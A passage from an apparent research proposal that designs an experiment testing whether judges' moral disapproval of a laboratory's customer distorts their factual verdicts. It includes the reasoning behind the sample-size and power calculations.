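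Half of the judges in each group would give a single verdict on whether the laboratory should go ahead, and then say whether the technique would work. The other half would give a split verdict, answering the factual question first and the moral question second. The main result would be the share of judges in each group who say the technique would work. If that share is lower when the customer is the jewellery company, disapproval has affected the factual answer. If the difference is smaller with a split verdict, splitting the verdict has helped, though the experiment couldn't show whether the separation or the order of the questions was responsible.

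Judges should also give a probability and restate the question in their own words. A lower probability would suggest that their beliefs shifted, while an unchanged probability with fewer "yes" answers would suggest that their threshold for answering "yes" rose. A restatement about whether the technique should be allowed would reveal that they had substituted a moral question for the factual one. Some of the debates should be about techniques that don't work, because on those a judge who disapproves will tend to be right for the wrong reason.

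To compare two groups in which shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> say "yes", each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

judges. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If 55% say "yes" for the hospital and 45% for the jewellery company, *n* is about 390.

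Testing whether a split verdict helps takes more judges, because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. If purpose has a 10-point effect that disappears with a split verdict, the interaction is 10 points, and detecting it takes roughly 780 judges in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in total. If the split verdict only halves the effect, the interaction is 5 points and the total rises to about 12,400.

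Carro and colleagues planned for at least 20 people per cell, but they were looking for a much larger effect. They assumed an effect size (*f*) of 0.25, whereas a 10-point interaction near 50% corresponds to an *f* of about 0.05. The effect of purpose could also be smaller than 10 points. If it were only 0.11 standard deviations, as in the COVID-19 study of good and bad reasons for exposure, even the simple comparison would need about 1,300 judges per group.

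At 10 minutes per judge, the experiment with 3,100 people would take a little over 500 hours of judging time. Researchers could start with the two single-verdict groups, which need only 780 people in total, and add the split-verdict groups if purpose turned out to matter.
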